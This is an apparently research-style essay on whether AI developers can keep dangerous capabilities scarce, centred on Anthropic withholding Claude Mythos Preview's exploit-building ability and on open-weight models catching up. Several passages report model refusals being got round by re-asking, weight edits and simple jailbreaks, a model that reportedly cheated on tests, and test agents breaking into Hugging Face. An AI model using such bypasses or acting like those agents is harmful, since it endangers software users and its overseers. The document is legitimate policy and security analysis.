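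Even the strongest position in the supply chain gives its holder a chokepoint over training new frontier models, but not over everything buyers do with AI. A hacker, for example, doesn't need new chips if last year's model already does the job.

Chip suppliers would also find it much harder to refuse sales than Pfizer did. While chips are scarce, Nvidia can turn away one customer and sell the same chips to another at little cost to itself, but this doesn't reduce the world's total compute. To reduce the total, it would have to leave chips unsold. Execution drugs were a negligible part of Pfizer's sales, whereas the five hyperscalers account for more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

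## How capabilities reach cheaper models

An execution uses up the drug, so the state has to find another dose for the next one. Hospira's sales of thiopental didn't help anyone else make it, but a customer who buys answers from an AI model can keep them, copy them for free and train a competing model on them. Other developers can also catch up without those answers, because training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year.

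The effect of restraint depends heavily on how long cheaper models take to catch up, because a lone refusal can keep a capability scarce for only about that long.

### Better algorithms and cheaper chips

A better algorithm lets a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Pilz and colleagues cite two estimates for image classifiers. The compute needed to match the 2012 classifier AlexNet fell by 97.7 per cent between 2012 and 2019. An analysis running to 2022 found that compute requirements halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold improvement a year. Chips' performance per dollar also doubled about every two years, so the cost of a given level of performance fell about 3.6-fold a year.

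Those figures are old and don't cover language models. Epoch AI's data allow a rough newer estimate. They list models' training compute beside their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scores 126. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scores 133 on less than a sixth of the compute. That implies that the compute needed to reach a given score fell at least 2.8-fold a year. Google's small Gemma 2 9B implies a much faster fall, of about twentyfold a year. It came out 15 months after GPT-4 and roughly ties with GPT-4's June 2023 version on a fiftieth of the compute.

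Neither comparison isolates the effect of better algorithms. The newer developers may have trained on stronger models' outputs or optimized for the benchmarks, and a small model can score well on those while being weak at other tasks. Threefold a year therefore looks like a cautious assumption, and the rate could exceed sixfold.

Suppose a capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train today. The table shows how many it would take later if only algorithms improved.

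| Yearly gain in efficiency | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 5.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Sixfold | 5 × 10²⁶ | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |

A follower's own budget usually grows as well. If the capability takes *G* times as much compute as the follower has today, efficiency improves by a factor *e* each year and the follower's compute grows by a factor *b*, then the wait in years is

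t = ln G / ln(e × b)

If a follower has a tenth of the necessary compute and that amount stays fixed, it waits about 25 months when efficiency triples every year and 15 months when efficiency grows sixfold every year. If its compute also triples every year, slightly slower than world capacity has been growing, the waits fall to about 13 and 10 months.

Followers have sometimes reduced the compute needed to match a leader much faster than algorithmic progress would predict. Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored about the same in January 2026 on 5.8 × 10²⁴, about 86 times less. Even sixfold yearly progress would explain less than a threefold reduction in that time. Part of the difference is that Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, since OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher a month later on an estimated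 6.6 × 10²⁵. The compute a leader used to reach a capability is therefore a poor guide to how much the capability requires. But GPT-5 still used eleven times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, and their scores are close. If these estimates are even roughly right, general progress in algorithms doesn't explain the difference.

### Learning from stronger models

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may partly explain how capabilities reach cheaper models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute could stay competitive. (In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.) The paper tentatively concludes that distillation could reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

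DeepSeek retrained Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its R1 model. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 94.3 per cent on a set of maths problems, against R1's 97.3, and 62.1 per cent on a set of hard science questions, against 71.5. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 83.9 per cent in maths but only 33.8 in science. A small model can evidently pick up a narrow skill much more easily than broad knowledge. This weakens restraint when the end use is narrow, because someone who only wants exploits doesn't need a model that also knows chemistry.

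The training material is cheap. Distilling R1 took around 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. If a million tokens cost $20, 100 billion would cost $2 million, compared with the hundreds of millions it costs to build a leading system from scratch.

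In the formula above, if distillation cut the compute needed to a third, a tenfold compute gap would shrink to 3.3-fold. If efficiency and budget both triple each year, the wait would drop from 13 months to about seven. Seven months is within the range of measured lags, but the inputs are too uncertain for the match to count as confirmation.

Distillation has limits. To become good at long tasks, a model usually has to learn by trial and error, and copied answers can't replace the practice environments and large amounts of computing this requires. Leading developers can also keep their best models for internal use or offer them only to selected customers.

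Another shortcut is to start from a model that has already been pre-trained. Alibaba had already paid for the expensive pre-training of the Qwen models, so only post-training remained. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, argues in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that distillation shortens this costly last step from a strong base model to a near-frontier one. Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that companies keep improving models after release through further reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, or by giving them more computing time per question. Anyone who has the weights can use the same methods.

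### Published weights and ideas

When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use its capabilities without having to catch up. The model's built-in refusals don't offer much protection. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its tests of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got round this by asking again a few times. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-development tasks, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

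Running the weights also gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports the group's August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

The supply of strong open-weight models depends on relatively few developers, and their choices change. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing to release its next generation of models closed, with open versions to follow "eventually". Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek published R1. Developers that publish weights could therefore also practise restraint by selling access instead.

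Ideas can spread even when the models themselves are not shared. A small team of academics came close to reproducing the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with limited public information. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering, and several developers followed within months. One of the models that followed, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Epoch's guess for o1 is ten times that. Much of the benefit to later developers may come from seeing that an approach works, because they can then spend heavily on it without fearing a dead end.

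Leading developers have responded by keeping more of their methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost no such details about GPT-4 in 2023. Researchers still take what they know with them when they change employers. But they move both to and from the leading developers, and large developers read what small ones publish, so Epoch doubts that copied ideas favour followers enough to make up for a tenfold compute gap.

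### When the leader stays ahead

In Pilz, Heim and Brown's model, the same improvements that let followers reach an old capability (the access effect) also let the leader reach a new one (the performance effect). Whether the leader's advantage matters depends on the task.

Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra spending now barely improves accuracy and followers can catch up. Face recognition had also reached very low error rates on some tests, which may help explain why police lost so little when Amazon withdrew. Diminishing returns also help followers catch up, but more gradually.

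Other capabilities appear rather suddenly once a model is good enough. The leading developer then has a temporary monopoly, which is when its refusal to sell matters most. A small lead can also be very valuable in direct contests, such as algorithmic trading or litigation, where only beating the opponent counts.

An exploit for an unpatched computer either works or doesn't, so once a cheap model can write one, a better model adds little. But if defenders use the better model to find and fix the flaw first, the attacker needs a new exploit. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this defence works everywhere. In biology, someone might design a toxin with a weaker model, and defenders might fail to find a cure even with the strongest.

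Leaders also stay ahead by spending more. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, over twenty times the estimated cost of GPT-3 three years earlier. The extra spending increases how far the leader will have advanced by the time a follower reaches today's frontier, but it doesn't change when the follower gets there.

### How many months behind

AISI, CAISI and Epoch have each measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, also measures this gap, using 17 benchmarks. GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out on 16 June 2026.

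| Source and date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models since January 2023, ECI | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January 2026, ECI | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | about 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | about 6 months |
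| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | about 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Open models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Open models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

For each day in its study period, Epoch takes the best open-weight model then available and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It then averages the gaps between the two dates.

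CAISI assigns each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each benchmark task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. It models the chance that the model solves the task as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. CAISI finds the abilities that best fit the results, then checks which earlier American model had about the same ability. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, that model was GPT-5, released eight months earlier, and for GLM-5.2 it was GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

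AISI used 70 short tasks, for levels from technically minded novice to expert, and gave each model five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these simulations, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

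### Why the figures differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. Epoch counts an open model as caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamples. If Epoch required a higher score outright, its estimate of the lag would rise from four months to six. Epoch also appears to measure the lag from the last day before a clearly better model arrived, whereas AISI and CAISI measure it from the matched model's release. That difference alone could account for a month or more of the disagreement.

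The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. Developers can train for public tests, either deliberately or by leaving the questions in their training data. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI estimated that V4 looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

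Private tests can exaggerate the lag if testers run an open model through an outside host that has set it up badly. CAISI avoided this by running the models on its own servers and reproducing some of the developers' published scores. It still found the longer lag for DeepSeek V4, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain the whole difference between public and private tests. Open models were also about seven months behind on Epoch's benchmark of furniture assembly from photos, an unusual task few developers are likely to have trained for.

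Some public tests have become too easy to distinguish between the models. On three sets of competition maths problems, V4 scored 96 or 97 per cent, more than Opus 4.6 on each. Longer tasks may reveal differences that short ones don't, as AISI's simulated network attacks did. But AISI considers that evidence weaker because it had few simulations, and it couldn't tell whether models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan.

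All these lags are measured from when the public, or at least the testers, could use the leading model, but its developer has the capability earlier. OpenAI finished GPT-4's training 218 days before releasing the model, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Epoch notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, so its estimate of the lag may be too short.

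For unfamiliar work, six to eight months is probably a better estimate of cheaper models' lag than Epoch's four, because Epoch used a lenient test of catching up and mostly public benchmarks. The four-month figure is fairly solid for short hacking tasks, on which AISI and CAISI independently found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest claim that open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. Open models took 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the agent era, and they find that the time halves with each era.

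The three eras include only two halvings of the time open models take to catch up, and the figure for the agent era depends on the starting model. Cloutier and colleagues start that era with Opus 4.5 because most experts do, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests. An open model took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so starting there would mean the lag fell from 8.5 months by less than a third. The researchers also measure the time taken to match the first model of an era, and by then the leaders have released better ones.

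*How far behind are open models* finds that the lag has instead grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Epoch's average lag rose from three months to four, but this is weak evidence of growth. The gap in ECI points rose from about 7 to 8, and the newer figure's 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11 extends down to about the older figure.

Open models' lag in cyber capabilities shrank, at least for a while. AISI measured it at six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, and at four to seven months in mid-2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI used its own cyber index and put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Because the tests differ, Epoch's result doesn't show that the lag has grown again, but it also doesn't support the idea that the lag is still halving.

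The date of measurement can also create an apparent trend. On the day Z.ai released GLM-5.2, its cyber lag was about four months. If no better open model had followed by mid-August, the lag would have grown to six months without any change in the model. Tests run just after a strong open release therefore tend to show short lags, while Epoch's daily average includes the time between releases.

These studies measure gaps that followers have already closed, so a developer considering restraint can't learn directly from them when followers will match today's best model. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. Epoch expects the general gap not to narrow much over the next two or three years, because export controls limit Chinese developers' access to chips. It thinks the gap could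 widen if leaders use their best models to speed up their own research.

### What a steady lag leaves with the leaders

Even if the lag stays at about six months, a few firms will always have the newest capabilities to themselves, and six months can make a large difference. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro when they were the latest American and Chinese models CAISI had tested. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time. If a dangerous capability first appears between those two levels, the leaders' restraint would keep it from everyone else for a while.

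A follower also needs chips to serve many customers, and chips are likely to get scarcer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the world's capacity to serve tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. But open models already run at large scale. Fireworks, a company that hosts models for others, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

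Prices per task suggest that open models can be much cheaper to use. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both always solved, using the developers' advertised prices. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real costs may differ. CAISI found a much smaller difference between V4 and GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability. V4 ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. The leading developers' own small models therefore also make older capabilities cheap. Those developers could withhold their small models too, but this would now achieve little because V4 is available.

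A shortage of chips would hardly deter someone who wants to carry out a single attack. One of AISI's simulated network attacks used up to 100 million tokens, at an estimated cost of $46 with GLM-5.2. Real networks have defenders that the simulation left out, so a real attack might take many attempts. But even if scarce chips tripled the price, each attempt would cost less than $140.

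## Withholding a finished model: the case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic used its lead over other developers to keep a capability scarce. Its model Claude Mythos Preview could turn software flaws into working exploits far more reliably than any model on sale, and Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. Several organisations kept testing rival models in the following months, so we can do a rough event study of what changed after the announcement.

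Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview for hacking. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, explains that the skill emerged from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Opus 4.6, from February, had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

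*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits as one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting the model's release. The company was most concerned that the model could combine partial exploits into a complete attack. It expected other developers to build models with the same ability, and wanted defenders to find and fix flaws first.

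Project Glasswing, announced on 7 April, gave the model to twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, and to over 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name. They were to use it to defend their own software and open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations followed on 2 June. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not join, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models.

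In June Anthropic changed what it withheld. SC Media reports that the company released a Mythos-class model, Fable 5, to the public with strict limits on hacking. It kept Mythos 5, the version without those limits, for vetted organisations.

On 22 May Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at Mythos's level would be widely available in six to twelve months, between late November 2026 and May 2027. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. This implies a similar date, since a model on the trend would reach the same level around November 2026.

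That trend describes the best models, and open-weight models were another four to seven months behind on hacking. If past trends held, an open model would have matched Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. Outside estimates were shorter. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that most assessments expected China to have such models in slightly less than a year, if it didn't have them already.

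### What rivals could do, month by month

The catch-up is easiest to follow on ExploitBench, a test built around 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The test divides the work of building an exploit into 16 capabilities, the last of which is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code inside the V8 process. A model's score is the average share of these capabilities that it achieves, so it can score quite well without ever producing a complete exploit.

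OpenAI was the first to come close, with GPT-5.5 scoring 41 per cent on ExploitBench against Mythos Preview's 57. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber beat even Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, and in July, according to SC Media, GPT-5.6 passed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Anthropic's lead over its strongest rival had lasted about three months. OpenAI also reserved its strongest hacking functions for vetted security professionals, so the public still couldn't buy them, but their scarcity now depended on two companies.

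Chinese developers of open-weight models were further behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Moonshot's July model at 32 per cent on ExploitBench, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an average of 76 per cent for the leading US models. Kimi K3 produced no complete exploits for the 41 flaws, while the leading models produced them for 20 on average.

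Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came much closer. When the company announced it on 14 August, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that GLM-5.3 scored 54 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent in Z.ai's own unverified tests. In September, Anthropic published its own test in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), counting only complete exploits. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410.

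The autumn tests used whole simulated networks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* describes 13 attack scenarios that the security firm Irregular based on real incidents. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* compares the result with Irregular's separate assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mediafax, citing WIRED, reported in November on tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models.

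| Date (2026) | Model | Tester and measure | Result | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 (closed) | CAISI and OpenAI figures, ExploitBench score | 41%; Mythos Preview 57% | Unclear |
| July | Kimi K3 (open weights) | UK AISI and CAISI, ExploitBench score | 32%; leading US models 76% | Off for US models; Kimi's own did not block the tasks |
| August | GLM-5.3 (weights two weeks later) | Z.ai, ExploitBench score | 54%; Mythos 5 78% | Mythos 5 has none for hacking; GLM-5.3 unclear |
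| September | GLM-5.3 (open weights) | Anthropic, complete exploits per attempt on ExploitBench | 12%; Mythos Preview 14% | Unclear |
| October | GLM-5.3 (open weights) | Irregular, attack scenarios completed at least once | 3 of 13; GPT-6 Astra 9 of 10 in a different test | GLM-5.3 as released, refused nothing; Astra unclear |
| November | A DeepSeek model (open weights) | Vals AI, objectives reached in two simulated networks | 73%; GPT-6 Sol Daybreak 81% | DeepSeek unclear; OpenAI's model was a restricted-access version |

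The safeguards matter because an attacker needs a model that will do what he asks. Testers who switch them off measure the abilities available to the developer rather than to its customers. When they found a gap between Kimi K3 and the leading US models, they were therefore comparing a model anyone could soon download with abilities that the American companies mostly kept from the public.

Z.ai's result and Anthropic's agree fairly well, although they compare GLM-5.3 with different models. Z.ai found it far behind Mythos 5, the June model, while Anthropic found it almost level with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score was only three points above the one Z.ai claims for GLM-5.3.

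A 12 per cent success rate is also more useful to an attacker than it sounds, because an attacker loses little by failing and can try again. If every attempt had an independent 12 per cent chance, ten attempts would produce at least one exploit about 72 per cent of the time. The true figure is lower because real attempts on the same flaw aren't independent.

GLM-5.3 may not have matched Mythos Preview on other software. Z.ai reported that it completed 105 exploit-building tasks with a two-hour limit. With the same limit, Mythos Preview completed 157 and GPT-5.5 completed 120 on ExploitGym, which covers 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. If Z.ai also used ExploitGym, as the matching time limit suggests, GLM-5.3 was still behind both models. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading US systems, which would put it at roughly their April level. Epoch's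 estimate of six to seven months would make it a little weaker.

Z.ai planned to publish the weights about two weeks after 14 August. Counting from 7 April, Mythos Preview's skill with browser flaws stayed out of general reach for a little under five months. Anthropic had forecast in May that this would last at least six more months, but it lasted just over three. Fasano and colleagues wrote on 29 September that models with similar capabilities "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has reasons to stress the danger of its rival's open weights, but this admission also makes its own forecast look bad.

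### How Z.ai caught up without access

Withholding Mythos Preview also kept other developers from distilling it by training their own models on its outputs. The Decoder suggests that this may explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 is strong on general benchmarks but weak on exploits. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain few examples of exploit-building. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's restraint slowed Moonshot because Moonshot relied on Anthropic's models. But the accusation is unproven, and Moonshot may have cared less about hacking.

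Z.ai instead let GLM-5.3 practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, which scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench in the British and American institutes' test, so the further training appears to have more than doubled the score within about two months. Withholding a model's outputs probably protects a skill only until a trailing lab decides to train for it directly.

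Hacking suits this kind of practice because a computer can check millions of attempts, for example by detecting whether a program crashed or whether an attack captured a password. In biology, checking an idea may take weeks in a laboratory, so a follower without access to the leader's outputs might need much longer. The five months are therefore a poor guide to how long a developer could keep other capabilities scarce.

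### Finding flaws and building exploits

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit for it, and Mythos Preview's lead was much clearer in building exploits. The best models had already nearly mastered every benchmark Epoch AI could find for discovering flaws in source code. Other evidence suggests that older and cheaper models were good at finding flaws before April. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

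The maintainers of curl, a library for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. However, curl is an unusually hard case because its code had already been through so many audits.

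In the summer, the security company Semgrep tested how well models find one common type of flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to open what he requests. On a measure that combines missed flaws and false alarms, GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent and the best Claude model in Anthropic's own coding tool scored 37. But GPT-5.5 scored 61 per cent in a system that Semgrep had built to direct models to the places most likely to contain the flaw, so the software around a model mattered more than the choice of model. Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that "detection was never the party trick", and that no open-weight model was then close to Mythos at generating exploits.

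By August, Z.ai was claiming a slight lead over Mythos 5 on CyberGym, with 84.5 per cent against 83.8. CyberGym gives the model a description of a known flaw, which the model must use to make the program crash, though press reports treat it as a test of finding flaws. Epoch suspects that the best models are already close to the highest achievable score, so a near-tie is weak evidence that the two models are equally capable.

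Tests that plant flaws in open-source code have another weakness, because a model that has memorised the original code can spot the flaw by comparison. In tests by Irregular, GLM-5.3 reconstructed parts of the original from memory in roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models do this as well.

The Israeli firm A Security avoided the problem by generating new web applications with 14 planted flaws each. Infosecurity Magazine reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of them in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent on average, as did the best of five closed commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. DeepSeek's model cost 81 cents per confirmed flaw, excluding some of the system's other costs, and the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. The test did not include Mythos, but by late November buyers evidently did not need it to find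 ordinary flaws in web applications.

Many attackers don't need to find new flaws, because users are slow to install updates. Anthropic's researchers gave the small GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. The model combined the two into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. Mythos Preview had made this kind of work easy in April. This result matters most for judging the refusal to release Mythos Preview, because attackers need a working exploit rather than a list of flaws.

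Defenders also gain from a model that can build exploits. An exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, which saves people from checking false alarms. Cloudflare, a cloud company, and Palo Alto Networks, a security firm, found that Mythos Preview could combine minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which flaws to fix first.

### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic said that within a month its partners had identified more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Finding a flaw makes users safer only once it is patched, and at launch over 99 per cent of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, according to a daily.dev summary of Anthropic's launch post. Researchers commonly give a vendor 90 days to prepare a fix before they publish. Only flaws reported in the first seven weeks of Glasswing could get the full 90 days before GLM-5.3's weights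 came out.

Epoch counted the high- and critical-severity flaws disclosed in the software of 21 large organisations. The count was 142 per cent above the 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing brought a lot of money as well as a new model, and the same organisations might have found some of these flaws by spending as much on older models.

Mosk's study is the most careful attempt to isolate the effect of access. It covers 177,104 publicly recorded flaws from January 2024 to October 2026 and compares the 13 named member firms (the twelve partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that could not join. Mosk uses difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the members' disclosures after the launch and subtracts the proportional change among the Chinese firms. This method assumes that the two groups' disclosures would have moved in parallel without Glasswing.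 Mosk finds no sign that the trends diverged before partners got early access in March, and no effect when he tests a false launch date a year earlier.

The members' disclosures more than doubled relative to those of the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 flaws per firm per month. The members disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws, and took no longer than before to fix the flaws people reported.

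The gain shrinks to about 40 per cent when the comparison is with 26 large firms outside China, according to a social-media summary of the paper that Mediafax reproduces. Members had previously averaged 29 flaws a month each, according to the same summary, so the 13 firms together disclosed between about 150 and 470 extra flaws a month, depending on the comparison.

Both ends of this range are open to doubt. Chinese firms could not use Anthropic's or OpenAI's public models either, so the larger estimate reflects access to American AI in general and probably overstates what Mythos Preview added. The smaller estimate stops in May because some of the 26 firms may have joined in June, so it misses the month when members' disclosures passed four times their 2025 average. Some of the 26 may also have been among the 40 organisations that Anthropic didn't name in April, which would make the difference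 look too small.

Attackers don't seem to have benefited from the extra disclosures. Mosk finds that the number of exploited flaws did not change. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the members' flaws within a month of publication, and that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. The share can fall without any drop in attacks because the members now publish more flaws. For example, if they used to publish 1,000 flaws and now publish 2,200, but attackers exploit 14 in both cases, the share falls from 1.4 to 0.6 per cent.

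The extra flaws may still have been worth fixing, because some attackers who had not found them by the spring might have found them in the autumn with the help of GLM-5.3. But Mosk records only when a vendor published a fix, not whether users installed it.

Another limitation is that the study measures what members gained from having Mythos Preview, which they would also have had if Anthropic had sold it to everyone. It therefore doesn't measure the effect of withholding the model. The case for restricting it depends on what attackers would have done with it between April and August, which nobody can observe because attackers couldn't buy it. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 came out without a catastrophe, but it was weaker at exploits and its public version restricted dangerous uses. Five months without an obvious disaster are consistent with the restriction having prevented many attacks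 or few.

The drawbacks of withholding the model are easier to see. Independent researchers, who look for software flaws in return for bounties, had no access to Mythos Preview. After April, those who had worked only on Glasswing members' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there, while their finds in other companies' software grew about two-and-a-half-fold. They remained just as active, so firms outside Glasswing got some extra help from researchers the model had displaced. But those firms had to defend themselves with weaker tools, and many of their customers have nothing to do with the Chinese or Russian government.

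### Restricting a use, or only delaying it

In September, OpenAI restricted one use of GPT-6 Astra rather than the whole model. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking capabilities, while other customers got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. In November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber for selected security customers. Anthropic's division between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 works in much the same way.

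This costs the developer less than keeping a model off the market, because it can still sell the model for other uses. It can therefore afford to continue for longer. But the safeguards have to distinguish attackers from defenders. In July, after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to investigate the breach. Safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

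Z.ai also borrowed from Glasswing. It gave selected partners early access to GLM-5.3, promised to keep the most sensitive functions for verified users, and held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that to his knowledge no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights after their release.

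Two weeks is short compared with the 90 days that vendors often get to fix one flaw, and the improved safeguards didn't make up for the difference. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic's researchers could also alter the weights so that GLM-5.3 refused less but did most normal tasks as before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman warned that open models with such skills would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai could have avoided the risks of open weights by offering the model only through its own servers, but it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have these tools too.

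The best-known earlier case of a staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it at first published only a small version, followed by larger ones in May and August. Also in August, two computer-science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own full-size version. OpenAI published the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The full model had been scarce for about six months before the graduates released theirs, not much longer than Mythos Preview's hacking skill was, even though GPT-2 was far cheaper to copy.

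### Training went on

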